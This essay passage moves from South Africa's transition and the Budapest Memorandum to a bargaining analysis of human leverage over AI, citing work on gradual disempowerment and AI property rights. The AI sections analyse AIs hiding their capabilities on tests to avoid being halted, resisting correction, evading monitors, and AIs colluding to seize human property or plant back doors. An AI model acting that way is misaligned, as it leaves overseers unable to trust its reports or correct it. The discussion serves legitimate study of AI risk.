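The argument against these protections is that they mostly harmed people the old regime had already wronged. Albertus and Menaldo report that two decades after apartheid, Black South Africans earned on average a sixth of what whites did, and that inequality was higher than when apartheid ended. The settlement was only one cause, as the ANC's corruption and poor schools also did a great deal of harm. But the pattern extends beyond South Africa. In the book's data from the early 1970s to 2006, democracies under unreformed authoritarian constitutions spent about half a percent of national income less on social programmes than other democracies and had less progressive taxes.

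Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different parts of the bargain. A new government gives up little each year by keeping a promise not to jail or expel a former ruling group, so it has little to gain by breaking it. But the majority loses something every year under a promise to leave most of the farmland with a small minority. Resentment grows, and so does the reward for any politician who breaks the promise. Zimbabwe's whites might have kept more if the land clause had let the government buy land faster in the 1980s, though Mugabe showed little urgency about land until his own position was in danger.

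Guaranteeing outgoing rulers' personal safety also harmed victims' families. South Africa's interim constitution promised amnesty for political crimes, but Parliament tried to give the families something in return by requiring applicants to make a full public confession. Of 7,112 applicants, 849 received amnesty. Prosecutors were supposed to pursue the others but brought very few to trial, and in 2025 President Ramaphosa set up a commission to find out whether ANC governments had blocked the cases.

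## Ukraine's nuclear weapons and the Budapest Memorandum

White landowners in South Africa could challenge their government in a court that it usually obeyed, but states that bargain with a stronger neighbour seldom have such a court. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal in return for reactor fuel, money and written promises from Russia, the United States and Britain to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014.

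### What Ukraine could withhold

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, there were about 1,900 strategic warheads in Ukraine, for long-range missiles and bombers, and some 2,500 shorter-range tactical warheads. *The Trilateral Process* (Pifer, 2011), by an American diplomat who took part in the negotiations, states that the strategic force alone was larger than the arsenals of Britain, France and China combined.

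The tactical warheads had gone to Russia by May 1992. President Leonid Kravchuk halted the transfers in March but let them resume within a month. On a visit to Washington in May, he said about half the warheads had left. The next day he said all had left except those of the disputed Black Sea Fleet.

Kravchuk's control over the strategic weapons was also doubtful. Both governments said that a launch from Ukraine needed orders from Moscow and from the Ukrainian president. The historian Mariana Budjeryn concluded in *Inheriting the Bomb* (2022) that Moscow alone could order one, and Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues discuss her evidence in *The Disintegration of the USSR* (2025). Kravchuk asked specialists for a "blocking button" to stop a launch, but they could not make one work, so he had to trust the commander of the missile army to consult him before obeying Moscow. However, retired Russian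 officers told Pifer that only Ukrainian personnel had guarded the warheads in storage, so Ukraine could probably stop warheads from leaving even though it could not fire them.

Soon after independence, senior missile officers spent a day explaining to Ukrainian officials what an independent nuclear force would require. Warheads lasted no more than 10 to 15 years, and many would expire by the end of the 1990s. Ukraine had no test site and would have needed its own supply of tritium, a gas that boosts a nuclear explosion and decays over time. The force would have cost billions of dollars, perhaps tens of billions, while the economy was shrinking fast. The government kept this review quiet, and Pifer suggests it did so to protect its bargaining position.

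Ukraine's leverage came mostly from its ability to delay other countries' plans. In 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union had signed START I, a treaty to reduce their long-range nuclear weapons. Russia refused to bring it into force until Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as a state without nuclear weapons. Washington wanted START I in force so that it could move on to deeper cuts, and it wanted other countries to extend the NPT indefinitely at a conference in 1995. Ukraine could obstruct all of this by doing nothing, but only for a few years, because the conference was approaching, the warheads were ageing, and Washington was withholding aid in the meantime.

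### Fuel in exchange for warheads

Kravchuk made a bilateral deal with Russia in September 1993, but it collapsed almost immediately, after critics in Kyiv complained that he had given up too much for too little. Ukrainian officials then wanted the Americans in the negotiations. In January 1994 the presidents of Ukraine, Russia and the United States signed the Trilateral Statement. Ukraine would send its strategic warheads to Russia, which would dilute their uranium. Russia would return an equivalent amount as fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations, less the cost of conversion. The United States would pay to dismantle the missiles, silos and bombers.

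Ukraine and Russia were to deliver in parallel. In the first ten months, Ukraine would hand over at least 200 warheads and Russia would supply fuel containing 100 tons of uranium. If the fuel had not come, Ukraine could have stopped shipping warheads, as it had in March 1992. This part of the bargain went fairly smoothly, and the last warheads left Ukraine by June 1996.

Russia's promise to respect Ukraine's borders was meant to last indefinitely, but once Ukraine had given up its nuclear weapons, it had nothing left to withhold if Russia broke that promise. Russia also put up no collateral that it would forfeit by doing so.

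### The six clauses

On 5 December 1994, at a summit in Budapest, Ukraine formally joined the NPT and the four leaders signed the *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession to the Treaty* (1994). It has six short clauses. Russia, Britain and the United States promised:

1. to respect Ukraine's independence, sovereignty and existing borders;
2. not to threaten or use force against it, except in self-defence or as the United Nations Charter otherwise allows;
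3. not to use economic coercion to gain advantages over it;
4. to seek immediate action by the UN Security Council if Ukraine faced aggression "in which nuclear weapons are used";
5. not to use nuclear weapons against it, unless it attacked them or their allies alongside a nuclear power;
6. to consult, together with Ukraine, if a question arose about these commitments.

If one signatory invaded Ukraine with conventional weapons, the others had to consult. If the invader used nuclear weapons, they also had to go to the Security Council, where Russia, Britain and the United States can each veto a resolution. No clause required anyone to defend Ukraine, send it weapons or punish the attacker.

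The first five clauses also only "reaffirm" existing commitments. James Baker, the American secretary of state when the talks began, accepted the idea of assurances provided they contained nothing new. Russia had already promised to respect its neighbours' borders in the UN Charter and the Helsinki Final Act, a European agreement of 1975. An invasion would break those promises anyway, so the memorandum gave Russia little further reason not to invade.

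American officials avoided the word "guarantee" because they associated it with their commitment to defend NATO allies. They chose "assurance" instead, and State Department lawyers kept the wording political so that the Senate would not have to approve a treaty. But the Russian and Ukrainian versions of the memorandum use the ordinary word for "guarantees" in their titles. *Assurances Are Not Guarantees*, an article in a Yale journal, reports that during the negotiations over the Trilateral Statement, the Americans read into the record that "guarantee" in the other two languages meant only what "assurance" meant in English.

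Ukraine's leaders knew the memorandum's assurances were weak. Budjeryn reports in *Looking Back* that Leonid Kuchma, who had succeeded Kravchuk and signed the memorandum, conceded afterwards that if Russia went into Crimea "no one will even raise an eyebrow". In October 2014 Ukraine registered the memorandum with the United Nations, which may help its claim that the text is legally binding. Even if the text is binding, it requires the other signatories to do only what its six clauses say.

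### What the signatories did in 2014 and 2022

Russian troops without insignia took over Crimea in February and March 2014, after protests had driven Ukraine's president from office. Russia annexed Crimea within weeks. Ukraine asked for the consultations promised in the memorandum. The American and British foreign ministers met their Ukrainian counterpart in Paris on 5 March, but Sergey Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, declined to join them.

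Russia has given several explanations. President Vladimir Putin suggested that the revolution had created a new state, with which Russia had signed nothing. By that reasoning, a change of government could cancel almost any treaty. The foreign ministry said that Russia had never promised to make part of Ukraine's population stay in Ukraine against its will. In 2016 Lavrov made the plainly false claim that the memorandum contained only one obligation, not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine.

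In February 2022, days before Russia invaded the rest of the country, President Volodymyr Zelensky said Ukraine had asked for consultations three times without success and would try again. Putin justified the invasion as self-defence under the UN Charter, which the memorandum's second clause allows, and accused Ukraine of seeking nuclear weapons. But the Charter permits self-defence against an armed attack, and Ukraine had not attacked Russia.

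The United States and Britain could say they had kept their own promises, since they had not attacked Ukraine and had been willing to consult. They imposed sanctions on Russia in 2014 and sent Ukraine large amounts of weapons and money after 2022, but no troops to fight. In the forum on Budjeryn's book, the Ukrainian scholar Polina Sinovets argues that Washington ruled out sending troops from the start because it feared Russia's nuclear weapons.

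The memorandum gave Ukraine's supporters an argument. In March 2014 they reminded Russia that it had given its assurances "in return for Ukraine giving up its nuclear weapons". But it is hard to show that Ukraine received any particular shipment or loan because of the memorandum, and countries that did not sign it have also helped Ukraine.

Russia did not try to take Ukrainian territory by force for almost eighteen years after the last warheads left, and in a 1997 treaty it recognised Ukraine's borders again. But during that time it leased a naval base in Crimea and could hope for a friendly government in Kyiv, so it had less to gain by breaking its promise. Those years are weak evidence of the memorandum's strength, because Russia broke the promise when it saw a large gain in doing so.

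### Could Ukraine have done better?

In *The Case for a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent* (1993), John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, argued that Ukraine should keep its nuclear weapons. He thought that Ukraine's army would eventually lose to Russia's, that no Western country would give Ukraine a meaningful guarantee, and that only nuclear weapons could reliably deter an attack. He imagined a surprise Russian strike that destroyed every Ukrainian bomber and 90 percent of the missiles. The 18 surviving missiles would carry 128 warheads, and Russia would be devastated if only 13 warheads reached its cities.

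Pifer reports that some members of the first Bush administration also saw a Ukrainian nuclear force as a hedge against a resurgent Russia, but nobody in the government challenged Baker, who wanted only one nuclear power to emerge from the Soviet Union.

Mearsheimer correctly predicted that Ukraine would not get a meaningful guarantee, but he was wrong to think it was certain to keep the weapons. His calculation also depends on missiles that Ukraine could not yet launch, though he knew this and wrote that Kyiv was developing its own command system. During that time, Russia would have faced its own commitment problem, because its neighbour was about to become much stronger and Russia would have had a reason to attack first. Mearsheimer thought Russia would hold back because it could never rule out a Ukrainian warhead exploding in a Russian city. He may have been right, but Ukraine's survival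 would have depended on Russia's restraint.

After the 2022 invasion, several American commentators again called Ukraine's disarmament a mistake. Responsible Statecraft (2023) disputed this, citing research in which Budjeryn stresses how expensive it would have been for Ukraine to build its own nuclear programme and how isolated the country would have been. The delay in disarming was enough to leave Ukraine without allies by early 1993. Pifer thinks Ukraine would also have lost large-scale Western aid, support for International Monetary Fund loans and its partnership with NATO if it had tried to keep the weapons. A new state with a collapsing economy could hardly have managed without that help.

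This seems the stronger argument, but it counts against keeping the weapons, not against demanding more in return for giving them up. Ukraine's parliament did hold out for more. It refused for months to ratify START I, then ratified it in November 1993 with so many conditions that Washington and Moscow rejected the ratification. Holding out helped Ukraine win compensation for its uranium and recognition as an equal party to the talks, but it did not improve the security promises, which Budjeryn found were substantively the same in 1994 as when the Americans first offered them in 1992.

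A slower handover would not have helped much either. Dmytro Pavlychko, a member of parliament, proposed scrapping the older missiles over seven years and the newer ones over the next seven, and joining the NPT only after that. If Ukraine had started in 1993, it would have finished in 2007, seven years before Russia took Crimea. Many of the warheads would have expired long before then.

Ukraine might have done better to ask for a specific response to an attack, such as automatic sanctions or weapons deliveries, which would have been a smaller commitment for Washington than a promise to fight. It is doubtful that Washington would have agreed even to that, because American officials refused to make any new commitment. Budjeryn also found in her interviews that there was little fear in the early 1990s that Russia would start a major war, so neither government had much reason to plan for one.

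### The guarantees under negotiation in 2025 and 2026

Ukraine has been much more exacting in the talks to end the present war. The proposals use several devices that the Budapest Memorandum lacked:

| | Budapest Memorandum (1994) | Proposals of 2025 and early 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Response to a Russian attack | Consultation, and an appeal to the Security Council if Russia used nuclear weapons | A military response and the return of sanctions |
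| Approval in Washington | The president's signature | A vote in Congress |
| Foreign troops in Ukraine | None | A European force, after a ceasefire |
| Duration | No end date | 15 years in the American draft |
| Ukraine's own forces | No nuclear weapons | An army of up to 800,000 |

An American plan of November 2025 came closest to making Russia forfeit something if it invaded again. Sanctions would return, and Russia would lose any recognition of the territory it had gained. The sanctions could hurt if governments that had resumed trade with Russia were willing to stop. Losing recognition would matter less, since Russia's army would still hold the land.

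In December 2025 the United States offered Ukraine a guarantee modelled on NATO's, under which members treat an attack on one as an attack on all. Zelensky said that the guarantee would last 15 years under the draft and that he had asked for up to 50. The time limit is a problem for Ukraine because it will still border Russia when the guarantee ends.

In January 2026 Britain and France signed a declaration with Ukraine that they intended to station troops there after a ceasefire. The troops would make a guarantee harder to abandon, because a Russian attack would endanger British and French lives. But Рублев and Фенин (2026), in *Расторгнуть контакт*, an article in the Russian newspaper Izvestia, reported in late November that Russia opposed any foreign troops or NATO presence in Ukraine. The guarantee does not need Russia's signature, but Russia can keep the troops out by refusing a ceasefire.

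In the Istanbul talks of spring 2022, Russia asked for a more direct veto. It wanted to be one of Ukraine's guarantors and to require all of them to agree before any came to Ukraine's defence. Ukraine refused because a guarantor that attacked it could then have blocked the response, as Russia already can in the Security Council.

Ukraine's army is a better safeguard than anything the country had in 1994. It was still fighting in December 2026, nearly five years into the full-scale war, although Mearsheimer had expected such an army to lose. Ukraine would keep its army after a settlement, whereas the 1994 bargain required the country to give up the weapons that had made the other side negotiate. The army still depends on foreign money and weapons, so other governments could weaken it by withholding them, without breaking any promise to fight.

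The guarantees were still under negotiation on 4 December 2026, when American, Ukrainian and European officials reviewed progress on them and called on Russia to agree a date for peace talks, according to the British Prime Minister's Office's *E5/NATO/EU/Ukraine Statement on Today's Ukraine Peace and Security Consultation* (2026). Two weeks earlier, UNN's *The Trump administration wants Ukraine and Russia to reach a peace agreement* (2026) cited press reports that the administration was urging Ukraine to settle by January because it feared the new Congress would increase support for Ukraine. If those reports are right, Ukraine may have more leverage in a few months, which gives it a reason to wait that it did not have in 1994.

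## How long people keep leverage over AI

People could lose their leverage over AI without any talks, as employers, armies and governments gradually find that they can manage without human work. Ukraine, by contrast, gave up its warheads in formal talks and knew roughly what it would get for them.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gave its name to the prospect of people gradually losing their leverage over AI. In its account, this could be catastrophic without any AI system rebelling, whereas most accounts of AI catastrophe involve a sudden seizure of power. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states and economies have served people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because neither could run without people. Firms make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have money because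 firms need their work. Wages have made up about 60 percent of American national income for over a century. Governments have needed taxpayers, recruits and officials, which gave them a reason to build schools and extend political rights.

Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd. An automated army would remove that check, along with much of the threat of revolt that helped extend the vote in Britain. Kulveit and colleagues think people might stay comfortable for a long time, living on investments or government payments while gradually losing influence. In a worse version, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they struggle to afford necessities.

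An employer's need for labor helps workers only if they can refuse to work, as the history of Black farm workers in the American South shows.

### Oil states as a preview

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) focus on the companies and governments that will own the AI. In their view, powerful organisations look after ordinary people because those people bring in money and can threaten the organisations' hold on power. AI that replaces workers would remove the first reason and weaken the second.

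Drago and Laine's main evidence comes from countries that depend on oil. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and each still had the autocrat who took power in the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, attribute such differences to how threatened each ruler feels. Oman's sultan spent his first years in power fighting a rebellion. If Eibl and Hertog are right, Omanis got clinics because they could threaten the sultan's rule, even though the state did not need their taxes.

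Norway also has a great deal of oil, and its national fund holds more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine credit good government, and cite research finding that countries that were already democratic when they found oil mostly stayed democratic. But only about 30 percent of Norway's state revenue comes from oil, so the state still needs its people's work and taxes. Its example therefore doesn't show whether democracy survives without that need. Drago and Laine expect AI to be a harder test than oil, because oil eventually runs out and states need some people to pump, sell and defend it.

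### The share people need

Mohseni's *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) turns these arguments into a bargaining model. People and AI bargain over how to divide the world's resources, and each side has a fallback if they fail to agree. The model treats AI as a single party that behaves as if it had goals, without assuming it has an inner life. If AI remains a tool, the second party is whoever controls it, so the same algebra covers Drago and Laine's version.

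Four quantities matter most:

- **h** is the share of resources that people need to be as well off as they were before AI.
- **θ** is AI's independence, the fraction of its full output that it could produce without people.
- **γ** is the cost people can impose if bargaining fails, as a fraction of AI's full output.
- **α** is AI's care for people, the weight it gives to their welfare rather than to its own goal. It runs from 0 to 1.

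Mohseni models people's welfare as 1 − e^(−sx), where x is their share of resources and s is how productive AI has made each unit they hold. Before AI, people held all resources (x = 1) and s was 1. They are equally well off afterwards if sx is still 1, so the share they need, h, is 1/s. If AI makes resources three times as productive, people need a third of them to be as well off as before.

Now suppose AI has no care for people and could produce 100 a year with all the resources and full human cooperation. Giving people a share x leaves it with 100(1 − x). If bargaining fails, it produces only 100θ, and people destroy 100γ of that. It therefore does better with the bargain as long as

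100(1 − x) > 100(θ − γ)

which simplifies to x < 1 − θ + γ. People need more than h to be better off than before, so a bargain that suits both sides can exist only if

h < 1 − θ + γ

The term 1 − θ is AI's dependence on people. Together, its dependence and the harm people can do have to exceed the share people need. (People must also get enough to keep working, but in these examples that takes much less than a third.)

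The stages below are invented, with h fixed at 33 percent:

| Stage | Independence (θ) | Cost people can impose (γ) | Most that AI would concede | Can people get 33 percent? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 0.20 | 0.10 | 90 percent | Yes |
| Middle | 0.60 | 0.05 | 45 percent | Yes |
| Late | 0.80 | 0.03 | 23 percent | No |
| Full independence | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1 percent | No |

AI's output cancels out of the condition, so greater capability ends people's leverage only by raising θ and reducing γ. For example, if people can destroy 10 units of output, that is a tenth of the total when AI produces 100 units but only a hundredth when it produces 1,000.

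People may also get a bad bargain while AI still depends on them, because AI may not have to concede as much as it would be willing to. If a breakdown in talks would leave people half as well off as before AI, and AI has all the bargaining power, it has to offer them only enough to match that outcome, about 13 percent of resources, even in the early stage. In Mohseni's main illustration, which leaves out the losses people can inflict, the bargain turns bad for people when AI is about a third independent, though an acceptable one remains possible until AI is two-thirds independent.

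### How much care would be enough

Once AI is fully independent and people cannot hurt it, they keep their old standard of living only if it cares about them. It will give them slightly more resources only if α times the benefit to them exceeds 1 − α times the loss to its own goal. With s at 3, an extra unit of resources is worth about 1.1 to people at their old standard of living. If AI has all the bargaining power, α has to exceed 0.48 when that unit is worth 1 to AI, 0.90 when it is worth 10, and 0.99 when it is worth 100.

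The direction of the result matters more than the exact figures, which depend on the model's units for each side's welfare. If a more capable AI can always do more with extra resources, the care it needs approaches 1.

AI systems' care for people also has to survive competition among those systems. Suppose one version leaves people a third of its resources, another keeps everything, and versions that keep more spread faster. The selfish version will take over unless penalties take at least a third of its resources on average. If monitors catch it 60 percent of the time and take half its resources each time, it loses only 30 percent on average and still takes over. Mohseni counts a developer's decision to retire a system as a penalty, so for now people largely control which systems spread.

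### Stopping a transition that could benefit everyone

Mohseni next assumes that people can halt the move to a more capable, independent AI. Suppose people now get 60 a year and AI gets 40. The new AI could produce 1,000 but would be strong enough to leave people only 30, so they halt. Both sides would prefer that people get 100 and AI get 900, but AI cannot commit to that split. This is the commitment problem that Fearon described between states, except that the declining side stops the change instead of starting a war. If AI could commit to later terms, people would halt only when no later division would benefit both sides.

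An AI that partly cares about people can make them more likely to halt a mutually beneficial transition. Mohseni examined a range of possible futures and found that people halted the transition in 65 percent of them when the AI didn't care about people. When α, which measures how much the AI cares, was 0.8, the figure rose to 86 percent, because the AI already gave people a good bargain and they had more to lose. It fell to zero once α passed about 0.995.

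The model's assumption that people act as one is generous. An actual halt would require rival companies and governments to stop together, including those that expect to own the new AI. If they cannot, people lack the leverage they have in the model, and AI's side has less reason to offer binding terms. Any such terms would also reflect the balance of power at the time of the agreement, so Mohseni recommends settling them while people can still halt the transition.

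People also need to know when to stop an AI. Suppose they would stop any AI they knew was highly capable, and that continuing is worth 100 to such an AI. Hiding its ability loses it 10 whether or not it is caught, and tests catch it 30 percent of the time. Hiding is then worth 60 on average, while an honest result is worth nothing. If highly capable systems are rare enough for people to trust a low score, every highly capable AI hides its ability, whether or not it cares about people. People then learn little from a low score, and catching an AI hiding its ability does not show that it is hostile.

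Mohseni cites research showing that people can get language models to deliberately underperform on such tests. This shows that models can conceal their abilities, but not that they tend to do so unprompted. The result also doesn't account for any value an AI might place on honesty, which could lead a caring AI to reveal its ability. The practical advice is still sensible, because a rule that halts AI for being capable, whatever else people know about it, gives AI a reason to hide what it can do.

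### Who owns the chokepoint

Even if AI depends heavily on something people supply, most people may not gain from it. Suppose a data centre needs a service, would pay up to 100 for it, and can get it from either of two identical groups. Without a deal, each group would have 10. Because the data centre needs only one of them, if one group asks for 50, the other can ask for 40, and they undercut each other until the price is 10.

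Only a supplier without a substitute, or suppliers who act together, can hold out for more. West Coast dockworkers did so through a union that could close every port. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5 percent of the population controls what AI depends on. Even if AI doesn't care about this group at all, the group stays better off than before AI until AI is 92 percent independent. When AI is only half independent, everyone else needs AI's care for them, α, to be 0.81 to stay better off. The groups differ because Mohseni assumes that the majority has less bargaining power and more to lose from a breakdown. With the small group's advantages, the majority would need no care at that stage, so the example shows only that most people could do this badly.

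### Comparative advantage

Some economists expect people to keep well-paid work even if AI is better at everything. Suppose an AI server can produce either $1,000 worth of research or ten reports in an hour, while a person can write one report an hour and cannot do the research. Each report written on the server means giving up $100 worth of research, so a person could earn almost $100 an hour writing reports despite being ten times slower.

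This works only while servers are scarce. If companies keep building them until another hour of server time is worth only the $5 it costs to supply, each report costs 50 cents, and an hour of the person's work is worth the same. According to Mohseni, the economics writer Noah Smith, who makes the case for comparative advantage, accepts a similar exception: if people can turn energy into computing, it might be profitable to starve humans to make more AI.

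Another question is whether people will run out of tasks. Nottingham discusses a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which the answer depends on how complex work can become. Some tasks always remain for people unless complexity has a limit, in which case AI eventually does them all. Nottingham initially hoped for unlimited complexity but came to doubt that it would be enough, because high wages for the remaining tasks would give companies more reason to automate them. In the chart that Kulveit and colleagues adapted from Korinek and Suh, wages rise at first and then collapse before AI has taken over the last task, so rising wages would not show that people's position was secure.

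Society could reserve some jobs, such as priest and judge, for people, and parents may always prefer a human teacher. Drago and Laine reply that if a government no longer needs educated workers, parents' preferences do not give it a reason to fund schools. Mohseni answers more generally that people add something, as comparative advantage shows, but that to be as well off as before, they must add more than the share they need and be hard to replace.

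### A rich economy and limited wants

The share people need, h, could become very small. If AI makes the resources people use a hundred times as productive, h falls to 1 percent. Mohseni objects that needing so little does not give an indifferent AI any reason to keep people, since every unit they receive is a loss to it. That is true, but people need less leverage to secure a smaller share. Even if AI were fully independent, people who could destroy 2 percent of its output might secure the 1 percent they needed. The outcome then depends on whether h falls faster than γ, and h can fall only so far because people need food, land and energy.

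Growth also reduces how much AI needs to care. If s always equals the value of a unit of resources to AI, the required α stays at about 0.73 no matter how capable AI becomes.

Limits on what AI wants would have a similar effect. Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of its parameters. Where AI was highly independent, had strong bargaining power and could do people great harm, the median α required was 0.98 if the value of resources to AI grew with its capability, and 0.51 if it did not. These figures depend on the parameter ranges Mohseni chose, and it is unknown whether future AI will have open-ended goals. Limited wants seem less likely if governments control the AI, because rivals competing for military power seldom decide they have enough.

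Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who favours giving AI systems legal freedoms, argues that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them, because people who lose influence become less of an obstacle even as they become easier to attack. He compares them to modern hunter-gatherers, whom hardly anyone regards as a threat. Mohseni accepts that people would keep what they had before AI if AI could get everything it wanted without using what they own. But an AI that wants land or energy could leave people worse off just by outbidding them. Hunter-gatherers are a discouraging precedent, since they lost most of their land to farmers and ranchers who wanted it and did not need them.

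Mohseni adds that people may want to be able to correct AI as well as live comfortably. An AI with modest goals might provide that comfort but resist being corrected. The more effective human oversight was, the more the AI would have to care about people to accept it.

### Would institutions hold?

Laws could protect people who had nothing left to withhold. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Mohseni cites, expects people to live on what they own as long as everyone accepts the same law. AI systems or their owners might need property law to deal with one another, and violating people's property rights could make that law less reliable for themselves. In the model, this incentive raises γ even if people can do nothing themselves. Large American states have a similar reason to respect Wyoming's vote in the Senate.

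The danger is that only people would lose their property rights. AI owners could keep honouring one another's contracts while taxing or expropriating everyone else, much as Zimbabwe's government seized white-owned farms without abolishing property in general. Mohseni argues that people who have legal rights but no leverage depend on whoever enforces the law. If AI enforces it, the outcome depends on how much the AI cares about people, or on how much its controllers do if a few people control it. Kulveit and colleagues see a related risk in relying on government payments to replace wages, because the state would gain leverage over people just as it stopped needing their taxes.

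Institutions still have a role under these arguments, but it is hard to see how a law could protect people if nobody with power lost anything by breaking it. Mohseni's conclusion that only care can replace leverage depends on the model's assumptions that AI will become almost fully independent and that the losses people can impose will shrink relative to its output.

### How fast AI is learning to do remote work

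*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that these scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Recent progress has been fast. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, measures how often AI can complete a freelance project from start to finish. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, it contains 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total. Human judges count a result as a success if it is at least as good as a paid professional's.

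The best AI system succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects in October 2025. By the middle of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, or 16.1 percent, according to Clark's *Import AI 464* (July 2026). In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent in results released with Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Some of the earlier rise came from better software around the models, but that doesn't matter to a client if the work is good enough.

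The index covers work that a freelancer can do on a computer but leaves out the jobs that keep the computer running, so a success rate of 41 percent does not mean that AI is 41 percent independent of people. An AI that could do 99 percent of all tasks might still produce very little without people if the last 1 percent included repairing power lines. AI's independence could therefore stay low for years and then rise suddenly once machines could do the last essential jobs.

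Office work also involves more than finishing a well-defined project. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI on tasks from their own research organisation, Epoch AI, such as graphic design and planning research. The best models earned about 65 percent of the available marks in October, and Claude Fable 5.2 earned 82 percent in November. However, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Employers still need people for such work, but may need far fewer if AI does four-fifths of it well.

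### Chips, power and physical work

AI depends on people most for physical work, such as building data centres, maintaining power stations, mining metals and running chip factories. Drago and Laine expect manual work to keep some of its value until robots improve, and Anthropic reported substantial progress on robotics evaluations in November 2026. Mohseni recommends tracking how much of AI's labour, chips and power still requires people, which the usual capability tests do not measure.

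The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of those chips. These chokepoints give the companies and their governments leverage. An individual technician at either company has much less, unless colleagues also refuse to work.

Refusing to supply chips also takes years to have its full effect, because the chips already in data centres keep working. Cutting off electricity would stop many data centres within days, once their backup fuel ran out. But most people cannot do that either. Utilities and governments can, so most people's influence over AI's power supply depends on their influence over governments, which in democracies still need their votes.

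## Proposals to secure human standing while AI still depends on people

AI companies and governments still need people's work and votes, and Mohseni recommends that people settle terms with AI before that changes. Lawyers, economists and politicians have suggested possible terms. Some want AI systems to be subject to the same property law as people. Others would give the public shares in AI companies, train AI to obey the law, or let more workers bargain before their employers automate.

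### Property law that AI would also need

In his 2009 Overcoming Bias post *Prefer Law to Values*, Robin Hanson argued that people should care more about whether robots respect the law than whether they share human values. He compared this to choosing a country to retire to. Retirees have few skills to sell, so it matters more that their neighbours respect property than that they share the retirees' values. He thought the law could protect people even after robots had become vastly more capable, as long as robots also used it among themselves.

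Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* explains why AI systems might want to keep such a law. Assadi, who works for a company that sells training environments to AI labs, proposes letting AI systems with lasting goals of their own refuse work, earn wages and own land or shares. People might eventually do no useful work and live on rents and dividends.

Assadi's main example is Alaska, where property outside federal ownership is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to take it, and would easily win a war against Alaska. He thinks they hold back partly because they care about Alaskans, but mainly because everyone else would wonder who was next and stop working and investing. He points to Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks confiscated factories and grain, and industrial output fell by 80 percent. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so confiscation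 caused only part of the collapse.

An AI that owned property would have a similar reason to leave human property alone. Suppose its property is worth 100 and its share of seized human property would be worth 5. If it thinks the seizure would add ten percentage points to its own risk of losing everything later, it expects to lose 10 and opposes the seizure. But if it expects other AIs to treat people as a special case, the added risk may be only one point. Its expected loss is then 1, so it joins in.

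In *48*, an episode of his podcast AXRP, Filan put to Assadi the obvious special case in which AIs could agree to take property only from those who no longer produce anything. An AI that was still useful would then have little to fear. A market can work well for those inside it while shutting others out, even if *Liberalism Forever* (2026) is right that the case for markets largely holds in the far future.

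Assadi replied that newer AIs will make today's obsolete too, so an AI that hopes to live on its savings should not help to establish that rule. The most capable AIs might never become obsolete, but weaker ones that still did useful work could strike if they felt threatened. Filan answered that the strongest AIs could seize the weaker ones' computers and run more copies of themselves on them, which human conquerors cannot do. Assadi thought the weaker AIs might wreck the computers first, and that small AIs would probably remain the cheapest way to do simple work.

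If Assadi is right, AIs would enforce the guarantee themselves, even if people were no longer useful or strong. But the proposal requires many AIs of unequal ability, each unsure of its own future.

### When AIs could safely take human property

Assadi accepts that a single dominant AI would have no use for property law, because it would have nobody else to reassure. One AI might pull far ahead by improving its own software. In the model he uses, improvement speeds up if each doubling of total research effort doubles the software's efficiency more than once. He puts the chance of such runaway improvement at only 5 to 10 percent, because the supply of chips could not grow in time and the AI would have to generate all its own data. He published that estimate around the start of 2026, before most of the year's rapid gains in remote work.

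AIs that coordinated perfectly could also divide up human property without endangering their own. Assadi doubts that they could coordinate this well, because they would still have private information and trouble committing to agreements, the same two obstacles to bargaining that Fearon identified between states. They might jointly build another AI to enforce their agreements, but one of them could hide a back door in it.

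The most serious danger seems to be a property law that covers only AIs. Assadi argues that large differences in sophistication rarely lead to confiscation within a shared legal system. Amazon, for example, does not rob a man selling ice cream on a beach, though he may never understand how Amazon works. The clearest case Assadi knows in which the stronger side gained by taking everything is the British colonisation of Tasmania, where the two sides had no law in common. He expects AIs to join human society gradually, so people would share a legal system with them, as the ice-cream seller does with Amazon.

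The Cherokees are a harder case for Assadi. They had treaties with the United States, and many had taken up the kind of farming that Thomas Jefferson's government urged on them. Andrew Jackson's government stripped them of their land anyway. Assadi says this hurt Americans considerably, because other tribes then distrusted their offers. But white Americans treated the Cherokees as a separate category and did not conclude that their own farms were at risk. AIs could likewise treat people as a separate category.

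Assadi thinks AIs are more likely to unite against people if people deny them rights, because the AIs would then share a grievance. In *Chalmers Reply #2* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson similarly recommends making the division between robots and people less prominent.

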